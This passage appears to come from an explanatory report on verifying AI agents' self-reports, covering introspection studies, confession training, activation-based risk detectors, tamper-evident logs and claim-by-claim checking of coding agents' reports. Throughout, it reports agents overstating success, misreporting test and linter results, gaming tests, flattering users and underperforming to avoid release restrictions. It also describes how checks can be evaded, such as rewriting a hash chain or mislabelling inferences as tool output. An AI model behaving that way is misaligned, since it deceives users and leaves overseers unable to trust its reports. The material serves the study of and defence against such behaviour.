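These models may have had no useful access to their own workings, or they may have had some and failed to use it. Researchers run introspection experiments to try to find out which.

In Lindsey's planted-concept test, the prompt explained that a researcher might have planted something. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without a planted concept.

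When Opus 4.1 reported something, the report was usually worth taking seriously, but the lack of a report was weak evidence that it had noticed nothing. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model answered that it hadn't noticed anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. The model also relied on being told what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

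*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives exact definitions for such results. The detection rate, $P(\text{detect}\mid\text{injection})$, is the probability that the model reports something unusual when researchers have injected a concept. It counts as evidence only if it exceeds the false-positive rate, $P(\text{detect}\mid\text{no injection})$, since a model that always answered yes would have a detection rate of 100%. The introspection rate, the stricter kind of measure behind Lindsey's 20%, also requires the model to name the concept.

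A model's answer also depends on whether the prompt suggests that it can introspect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity contained a clear signal that weakened in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

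Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is odd, without identifying its own internal activity as the source. They added trials in which they told the model, in ordinary text, that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported planted thoughts in these trials as well. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama-3.1-70B distinguished manipulated text from planted thoughts with close to chance accuracy.

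Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models because it requires access to the models' internals. They conclude only that passing the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an agent's situation. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the two cases would look identical in any log. The model relied on its earlier internal state, which Lindsey had altered, and so answered wrongly.

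Models are no more dependable when they explain their reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers put hints to the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

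Some apparent self-knowledge comes from a model reading its own output. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. Researchers found that a model could report its temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later experiments showed that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

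An agent whose introspection works a fifth of the time, even under ideal conditions, has no reason to rely on it for a fact recorded in a log.

### Training a model to answer for itself

Training can improve self-reports considerably. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. The researchers checked those answers against the assistant's behavior in sampled responses.

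They then compared the observer with other methods on five kinds of misbehaviour, such as gaming software tests or changing a moral judgment to agree with the user. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
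|---|---|
| Ask the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Decode its internal activity with another trained model | 0.796 |
| Give the transcript to a more capable outside model | 0.828 |
| Train the assistant on general honesty, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Train the assistant on questions about itself, then ask it | 0.877 |
| Train a separate observer role | 0.907 |

Without special training, an outside reader with the transcript did better than the assistant did when questioned about its own behaviour. The observer did better than both. Two larger models, trained on the same data but without the assistant's weights, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's internal state helped.

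The observer's advantage was largest for flattery and for estimates that shifted with irrelevant stakes, where the transcript often gives no sign of the cause. When the model invented code runs or claimed to be human, the observer only matched the best of the other methods. This fits the idea that a transcript is enough to establish what a model did but much less useful for establishing why.

The tests covered a single model, and the test about gaming software tests had only 40 items. When the methods required written reasoning before a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and an outside transcript reader scored 0.822. The study leaves open whether the observer introspects or has learned to predict the assistant well.

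The researchers' method for finding the correct answers is useful in its own right. In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food, and added that they thought it was. The assistant agreed. To test whether the user's opinion had caused this, the researchers asked the question again without it, in three neutral wordings. The assistant disagreed in 14 of 15 samples, but agreed in 4 of 5 when the opinion was included. Rerunning the question without the suspected cause showed the opinion's influence more clearly than the transcript or the assistant's explanation could have.

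### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another way to train for honest self-reports. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgment calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on its task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

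OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged across those tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it did so in half of the cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

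In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honesty even when the judge is easy to fool. If a lie gets past the judge half of the time, confessing still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half of the time. The judge should manage this, because a model that cheated can point to exactly how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones.

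One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to print the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

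This argument applies better to admissions than to denials. If a model confesses to nothing, the judge has no particular fault to check and must search the whole answer. A model that had learned which faults the judge tends to miss could leave those out of its confession.

OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deceit, but it seriously limits what agents can confess. If the web-shop agent wrongly believes it ran the full suite, even an honest agent won't report the mistake unless it first rereads the pytest output.

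Barak and colleagues add that a confession may answer only the questions included in its format. They also found that training seemed to make confessions worse on one test, which checked whether models would deliberately underperform to avoid a restriction on their release. The models admitted to giving wrong answers but often left out the reason.

### Using internal activity to decide when to look

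A model's internal activity can be useful even if the model describes it badly. Xu and colleagues' system, MCAIR, uses this activity to decide when an agent should consult its record.

At each step $t$, MCAIR saves a vector $h_t$, a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity just before it writes its next output. It joins the vector from the first step, a weighted average $\bar h$ of two or three recent steps, and the vector from the step where the agent writes its report:

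$$z=[\,h_1;\ \bar h;\ h_T\,],\qquad \text{risk}=\sigma(w^\top z+b).$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled runs, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. During a run, MCAIR uses the current step in place of the final one, so it can estimate the risk before the report exists.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested the system on 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models. In some tasks everything worked, while in others the agent could not do what the user asked because, for example, the file reader was broken or the requested document didn't exist. The researchers labelled each run using the two completion judgments described earlier, and counted an agent as faithful if it disclosed that it had used another source.

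MCAIR was compared with two language models acting as judges. Each judge saw the task, its files and the final report, either with or without the full trajectory. The figures are AUC, also called AUROC.

| Detector | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, report only | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full trajectory | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, report only | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
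| DeepSeek-V3.2, full trajectory | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| MCAIR | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was better at judging all three agents when it had the record. GPT-4o-mini barely improved on two of them and got worse on the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that the tool errors and abandoned drafts in long trajectories distract a judge. Giving a judge the last 30% of the trajectory often worked as well as giving it the whole trajectory.

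MCAIR's lead is partly due to the dataset, in which every unfaithful run came from a task that could not be completed. A detector that only recognised those tasks, without using the report, would score about 0.82 on the full dataset. MCAIR scores higher, so it also detects something else, but part of its signal may be that the agent is stuck.

When used for correction, MCAIR starts auditing the agent's progress and report once the estimated risk passes 0.5. With the standard prompt, which told agents not to give up, these audits cut the rate of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B. A prompt asking for honesty lowered the rates to 33.1% and 37.7% without MCAIR, and to 9.8% and 14.0% with it.

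Both of MCAIR's audits lowered the rate. For Gemma3-12B, it averaged 17.2% across the prompts with the full system, 30.7% without the audits during the run and 35.7% without the audit of the final report. But none of the comparison prompts included an instruction to audit at fixed points, so the experiment shows that audits triggered by the risk score help, but not how much of the benefit comes from their timing. The measure also doesn't count cases where agents become too cautious and fail to report work they completed.

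MCAIR needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of proprietary models don't have. They could use a simpler trigger, such as requiring the agent to open the log before it makes any claim about tests.

### Which source settles which question

The evidence is strongest for questions about reasoning. Huang and colleagues compared revision with an answer key to revision without one, and compared debate to a vote among independent answers. The June 2026 analysis then showed where a model can safely do its own checking.

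The experiments that directly compare ways of finding out what an agent did use outside readers of the record. A capable judge did better with the trajectory than with the report alone, and an outside model with the transcript did better than the assistant questioned directly. Neither experiment had one agent answer the same questions from reflection and then from its log. The case for having the agent open the log itself is therefore an inference, though a simple one, because the log contains the answer and reflection can only reconstruct it.

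Preferring a new test to a log entry for checking the present state is also an inference, drawn from the fact that the entry may be out of date.

Experiments have shown that models leave real causes out of their explanations. The log can't supply the missing causes, because different causes could have produced the same sequence of commands. Rerunning the task with a suspected cause removed can show whether that cause mattered, but only for causes that someone has thought to test.

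| Question | Best source | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The record | Direct comparison for outside readers; inference for the agent itself |
| Does the work function now? | A new test | Inference |
| Is this argument or calculation sound? | An outside check or a fresh attempt; rethinking is enough if the answer is easy to verify | Direct comparison |
| Why did the model act as it did? | Neither the record nor the model's word; reruns with a suspected cause removed give partial evidence | Direct experiments on the model's word; inference about the record |

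## Keeping a record the agent cannot rewrite

A log can contain a sentence written by the model, such as "the full suite is green now", directly below pytest's output. Unless the log marks the source of each line, a later reader (including the agent itself) can mistake that sentence for a test result. The harness should therefore label every entry with its source, and the model should not be able to set the label.

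Language models that read an agent's record can mistake the agent's own words for outside evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave three models the records of 140 coding runs and asked them to identify the fault in each. The models did so in 74% to 91% of runs. They also had to quote their evidence and mark which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. A program then traced each quotation to its author. The models overstated the share of quotations with outside support by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points, even though any tool output recorded by the harness counted as support.

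### Keeping the agent out

The simplest protection is a file permission. The harness runs under one account and the agent's commands run under another, which can read the log but not write to it. An append-only log is stricter, because it accepts new entries but no edits or deletions from anyone.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with such a log. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the log is stored outside both the sandbox and the harness. Anthropic first put everything in one container, and when the container failed, the log was lost too. The company separated the parts mainly so that runs could survive crashes, but this also keeps the log away from code that the model runs.

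Version control also gives some protection. Each Git commit has an identifier that depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. But an agent with ordinary shell access can amend commits or rewrite a whole branch. Commits are safe from the agent only once a copy is on a server where the agent can't overwrite them.

### A three-entry hash chain

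Git's identifiers are an example of a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and with a good one nobody can in practice find a second text that gives the same value. In a chain, the hash $h_i$ of entry $e_i$ also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i).$$

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, builds its log this way with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

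SHA-256 values are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler hash. Each entry is represented by one number. To get an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting hash is 5. In this example, the web-shop agent commits two files and pushes one commit after running its tests.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
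|---|---|---|
| 1. Pytest: 14 tests passed | 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 | 49 |
| 2. Commit: 2 files changed | 7 × 49 + 2 = 345, remainder 54 | 54 |
| 3. Push: 1 commit | 7 × 54 + 1 = 379, remainder 88 | 88 |

Now someone changes the 14 to 52. A checker recomputes the first hash and gets 87, but the log has 49. If the forger has also replaced the 49 with 87, the second hash should be 29, but the log has 54. If the forger corrects that too, the third hash should be 10, but the log has 88.

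A forger who corrects the third hash too has a chain of 87, 29 and 10 that passes every check. Only someone who noted the 88 somewhere else can tell. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid chain, 49 and 54, and again only an outside copy of the 88 gives it away. (The toy has a weakness that SHA-256 doesn't. Changing 14 to 111 leaves every hash as it was.)

Operators therefore copy the latest hash to a place they can't alter. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish one hash per batch of 100 events on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests, the full system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different readers different histories. They note that once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, the system protects only the older entries, and new ones may be false.

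### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when written. If the web-shop agent can add entries, it can add a false "52 passed", and the chain will still verify.

To test a hash chain against a dishonest writer, Dai and colleagues added one to the record kept by aider, a coding harness. They then made aider leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, so the check detected none of the omissions or inventions.

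Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and stored neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The problem was rarer across all five harnesses, where Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 records that nobody had altered would mislead a reader.

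The researchers found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness. One program sat between the harness and the model and stored every request and reply. Another recorded every process that started and every file that changed. A script then compared this log with the harness's record to find anything missing or added. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. On an earlier set, it had flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers widened its list of exemptions.

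In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log of model traffic, so that log also showed a pass. The process log still had the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A developer who trusts the framework and doubts only the agent's report can manage with an ordinary log that the agent can't write to. But that log isn't enough for a customer who doubts the company running the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even an append-only log requires its reader to trust the operator if the operator runs it.

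In an example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a firm's signed agent log verifies perfectly and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Zhao proves that if an agent can leave an action out of its log without changing anything else the checker reads, the checker can never certify that every action followed the rules, because its evidence is the same whether or not the action took place. The checker can still prove a violation, and one well-documented email may be enough.

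Even in the simple case of the web-shop report, the pytest entry proves that one run covered 14 tests, but it contradicts "I ran the full test suite" only if the log contains every command the agent ran. If the agent could have started another test run in a way the harness doesn't log, the claim would be unsupported but not disproved.

### What to store

For each tool call, a useful record needs at least the following.

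| Field | What it settles in the web-shop run |
|---|---|
| Call and arguments | Whether the agent restricted the tests with `-k rounding` |
| Full output | How many tests ran and how many pytest skipped |
| Exit status | Whether the command itself signalled a failure |
| Time and position | Whether the tests ran before or after the last edit |
| File version | Which code the tests ran on |

Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, along with any safety check or human approval in between. What ran can differ from what the model proposed, for instance if a check blocks the call.

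According to Richards and colleagues, each session's log in AgentLogs, the GitHub dataset, contains the developer's request, any reasoning the agent wrote down, the arguments and result of each tool call, and the number of tokens (word fragments) each step used. Sessions with a log average 45.6 tool calls. It is harder to tell which version of a file a log entry refers to, because the dataset has no commits of its own and doesn't link events on a pull request to log entries. Commits often appear in the logs as part of a tool call, but Richards and colleagues warn that they may be hard to extract reliably. To find out whether the tests passed on the final code, a reader may have to replay the edits in sequence.

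The logs need little storage. The entries for all 635,886 sessions take up 63 gigabytes, or about 100 kilobytes per session. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. The second log in *Hearsay* was larger, at 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

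Privacy is a harder problem, because tool outputs can contain passwords, customer data and private messages. Richards and colleagues collected sessions that were already public, without asking developers to opt in, and kept only each user's login, ID and account creation date. *SWE-chat* (2026), the opt-in collection that Transluce sampled, covers about 700 repositories, compared with 40,565 in AgentLogs. Its users are early adopters, who may not be typical.

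Erasing private text would break a hash chain that covered the text directly. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining only a hash of the content and the decision made about it. The content is stored separately in encrypted form, so the operator can erase it without breaking the chain. After that, the log still proves that an event happened, but it can't show details from the erased content, such as how many tests passed. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

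Law will settle only a little of this. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require a first group of high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

### When a summary replaces the history

A complete log on disk helps an agent only if the agent opens it, and on a long task much of the history drops out of the agent's context. Compaction replaces older steps with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as routine, with harnesses starting it well before the context is full.

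Compaction replaces a record written by the harness with one written by the model. In the web-shop run, the line "14 passed, 38 deselected" might become "tests pass". From then on, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, the summary is the agent's only record of those steps, and the next summary builds on it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the harness commits to a summary before anyone knows what the agent will later need. If the summary omits the 38 deselected tests, the agent can't find out about them by rereading it.

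In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history hurts its performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from there. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Each continuation had only as many steps as the original run had left, which may explain some of the failures.

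When a summary left out something critical, the agent was more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs where the agent stopped early with a wrong result.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) traced one such error in *Wait...what was I doing?*. A coding agent had to fix stray line breaks in text that users copied from a terminal program. In its reasoning, it worked out that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. After the harness compacted the history, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the better fix was impossible.

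The researchers repeatedly restarted the session from just before that point. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 runs with a model-written summary. In 26 of those summaries, the model had written flatly that the plan could not work, and some agents then treated this as their own finding, including one that wrote "Confirmed."

Woolford and Suzuki's own method keeps the agent's visible messages word for word but cuts tool outputs and reasoning. The agent is told what is missing and given a tool for searching the full stored session. With this method, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. Agents searched 37 times across 26 of the runs, mostly for exact tool output. Eight searches were for earlier decisions, and six of those recovered the plan. Five of the six agents used the plan at once and succeeded, while the sixth searched only after committing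 to another approach.

Searching was only part of the advantage. When the researchers removed reasoning from the search results, so that no search could return the decision, the agent still kept to its plan in 40 of 70 runs. All these runs also come from a single session. For log design, it matters that an agent has to know something is missing before it will look for it. When the researchers removed the text explaining what compaction had cut, agents still made 37 searches, but none were about an earlier decision.

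The model, not the harness, wrote the entry that rescued those five runs. A model's note of a decision is still good evidence of what it decided, but poor evidence that the plan works or that the agent carried it out.

Other systems also let agents search their history. Anthropic's hosted service has a function that returns stored events by position, so a model can reread what led up to a particular action. In a system from *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a coding agent searches folders of past runs with a small inspection script and returns only the positions of relevant steps. To avoid adding another paraphrase, a program then copies the original steps into the context of the model that answers the question.

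On long projects, agents also often leave notes for later sessions. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes a design from Anthropic in which a first agent sets up a list of features, a progress file and a Git repository, and later sessions add to them. An entry such as "Login page: done" in the progress file is only a claim, and a false entry can mislead later sessions. The repository contains the actual changes, so the next session can check the claim against them.

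Saved files can help an agent finish a task even without notes. Chen and colleagues had agents continue coding tasks without the history or a summary. Agents finished 71.9% of tasks when they started from the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, compared with 15.6% when they started from the original files and had the same number of steps.

### Gaps in an intact record

A complete, unaltered log can still fail to show what an agent's actions did, partly because tools have effects beyond what they print. If an agent runs a script, the entry contains the command and the script's output, but not necessarily every file the script changed or every request it sent. An entry for a sent email doesn't show whether the email arrived.

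Output can also be lost before it reaches the harness. If an agent runs `pytest | tail -1`, both the agent and the log get only the last line of the results. By default, most shells return the exit status of the last command in a pipeline, so the harness records a 0 from `tail` even if the tests failed. The logging software may also discard events. GitHub warns developers who build on its agent that some short-lived events never reach the session log and can't be recovered later.

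The largest gap in the record is why the agent acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models, it can expose private information, and some model providers may forbid storing it. GitHub has a field for the extended reasoning of Anthropic's models, but its contents are encrypted. Even readable reasoning may omit what influenced the model, as the experiments with hints showed. Human approvals have the same gap, because the log shows that someone's account confirmed an action but not whether the person understood it.

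## Checking a report claim by claim

Reports that contain false claims are often mostly true. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, false claims appeared beside real edits, passing tests and successful pushes. A single verdict on a whole report would either let the errors through or reject good work too, so a checker has to check each claim separately.

### The procedure

Suppose the web-shop developer sends the agent back to finish the job in the same run. The agent has already edited the two files where its search for `round(` found matches.

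| Step | Action | Tool output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Run `pytest` | 52 passed |
| 8 | Run the linter, keeping only its last line | "Checked 31 files. No fixes applied." |
| 9 | Commit the edits and push them | Commit `b41` pushed |
| 10 | Ask the live site for its status | Healthy, running commit `a90` |

The agent reports: "I fixed the rounding everywhere. All 52 tests pass, the linter is clean, and the fix is live and healthy." Commit `b41` contains the fix, and `a90` is the commit before it. A linter is a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it.

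The checker first splits the report into five claims, counting "live and healthy" as two. It also has to settle what each claim means before reading the record, or it may pick whichever meaning the record supports. Zhao describes a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. This leaves open which period the firm means and what counts as approval. Zhao rewrites the claim to cover emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, under version 3 of a written policy, and lists the three logs that would settle it and who writes each one. The new claim is narrower, but an auditor can check it. In the web-shop report, "everywhere" has to mean every place where the shop's code rounds a price.

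Next, the checker finds the entries that are relevant to each claim, including any that count against it. For the claim about tests, these are step 7 and any later edit, since an edit would make the test result out of date.

The checker then tests whether the evidence concerns the same object, conditions and version as the claim. This test is easy to skip because real evidence can still be about something else. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents answer questions from company filings. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

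A checker that only searched the filing for the number would have passed that answer. Across three agents, 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check had the right number but applied it to the wrong thing. Those figures also include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but without those cases the share was still 54% to 72%.

The checker then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. As with Zhao's emails, one exception contradicts a claim about every case, so a single missed file would contradict "I fixed the rounding everywhere". The search for `round(` can't support the claim, because code can also round a price by printing it to two decimal places. The claim is therefore unsupported, and the checker should say that a wider search is needed.

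A claim may well be true even when a check finds no support for it. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited claims by four autonomous research systems. The first audit, on a fixed budget, left 198 items undecided. A model with web access and more room to search then found support for 135 of them and a mismatch in 35, and could not decide the other 28. Treating every undecided item as false would have been wrong in at least two thirds of cases.

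The web-shop claims come out as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed the rounding everywhere | A search that would miss some kinds of rounding | Unsupported |
| All 52 tests pass | Step 7, with no edits since | Supported |
| The linter is clean | One line of its output | Unsupported |
| The fix is live | The site was running `a90` at step 10 | Contradicted |
| The fix is healthy | The status belongs to `a90` | Unsupported |

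Finally, the agent rewrites the report so that the evidence fully supports each claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents (2026)* recommends storing the claim, its evidence and the verdict as separate items. The agent can then correct a claim while the old version stays in the log.

### What a program can settle

An ordinary program can check some claims by looking them up. It can find out whether the agent opened a file or ran a command, what exit status the command returned, how many results a search found, and whether an edit followed the last test run.

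*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) introduces such a checker, called NabaOS. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, with details such as the number of results. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. In its reply, the model tags each claim with a receipt number and a source type, such as direct tool output, inference or an empty search. A program then compares the claims with the receipts.

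Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 invented replies with planted errors, 200 of each type, and 600 clean ones.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

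NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies. The detection rates are approximate at best. Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average 87%, and the two figures should match because each type was equally common.

The program sometimes missed even a wrong count, because it has to extract the number from a sentence before it can look anything up. Some misses came from replies in Chinese, which groups large numbers by ten thousands.

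A program can check an agent's claim that Alice sent three emails by counting them. If the agent infers from the emails that Alice seems worried about a deadline, the program can confirm that they exist, but deciding whether they sound worried takes judgment. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase can pass the check, and that a model could get around part of it by tagging its inferences as tool output.

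Claims about edits often need both kinds of check. A program can confirm from the diff that a file changed, but someone has to judge whether the new lines do what the agent says. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests (2026)* examines whether the descriptions that agents attach to their code changes match the code.

Strict automatic checks can also raise too many alarms. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) used a small language model to pick out sentences that claim a completed action, and a program to look for a matching receipt from a successful call. In 60 live test runs, the system caught 25 of the 26 replies with ungrounded claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Developers may soon ignore a check that flags more than a third of sound replies.

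A fixed rule can also give a wrong verdict. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their automatic scorer while debugging it. After they fixed these faults, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the check on what a number referred to rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, even though the model's answers had not changed.

In the web-shop report, a program can settle the claim about tests and detect that `a90` and `b41` are different commits. Deciding whether "No fixes applied" means that the code is clean requires knowing how that linter words its output.

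### How coding agents' claims go wrong

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed study of false claims in real coding work. They started with complaints that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They compared each claim with the record and sorted 339 into eleven subtypes. They left another 56 unsorted because the record did not establish what had happened.

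| Category | Claims | Subtypes | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work (110); failure under a promised condition (71); intermediate result taken as proof (56) | Which required outcomes did the run establish, and under what conditions? |
| Misreporting observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong check result (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) | What does the full output contain? |
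| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) | What evidence rules out other causes? |
| Misattributing evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) | Does the evidence belong to this object and version? |

Some claims fall under more than one heading, so the counts add up to more than 339.

The web-shop agent's claim about its linter is based on a real case. An agent ran a linter called Biome and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" and reported "All clean". The line proved that Biome had run, but not that it had found no errors, because the filter had removed the part of the output that would have shown any. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages.

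The claim about the live site is also based on a real case. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

In another case, an agent said its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The fix was on the pull request's branch but not in the merged version.

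The agent that pushed to the wrong repository and reported "Done" had made a different mistake, which Yang and colleagues classify as incomplete work. Its passing tests didn't show whether the changes had reached the pull request. To find that out, a checker needed to compare the latest commit on the pull request with the one the agent had pushed.

Other agents changed real code that did not control the behaviour they promised. One raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds in that test, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

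Technical explanations are harder to check, because a repair can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. When an app played no sound, a subagent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. The main agent reported as fact that this component was the cause. A later version played sound, but it bypassed several other components as well as that one, so the cause remained unknown.

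The 69.3% figure covers only errors that a developer noticed and an agent admitted. People often discover a false "done" as soon as they try the software, while a wrong explanation may never cause visible trouble. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of these.

### How common the errors are and what they cost

To estimate how common the errors are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports, each from a different session, and checked them whether or not anyone had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more. A checker that stops at the first error will therefore miss others in most faulty reports.

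The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was absent. They also did not count claims they could not resolve, so the true share of unfaithful claims may be higher.

In the complaint cases, resolving a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Part of that gap may come from faults in the software, since a developer whose program still crashes would be annoyed even if the agent's report were honest.

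### A detector compared with a plain request

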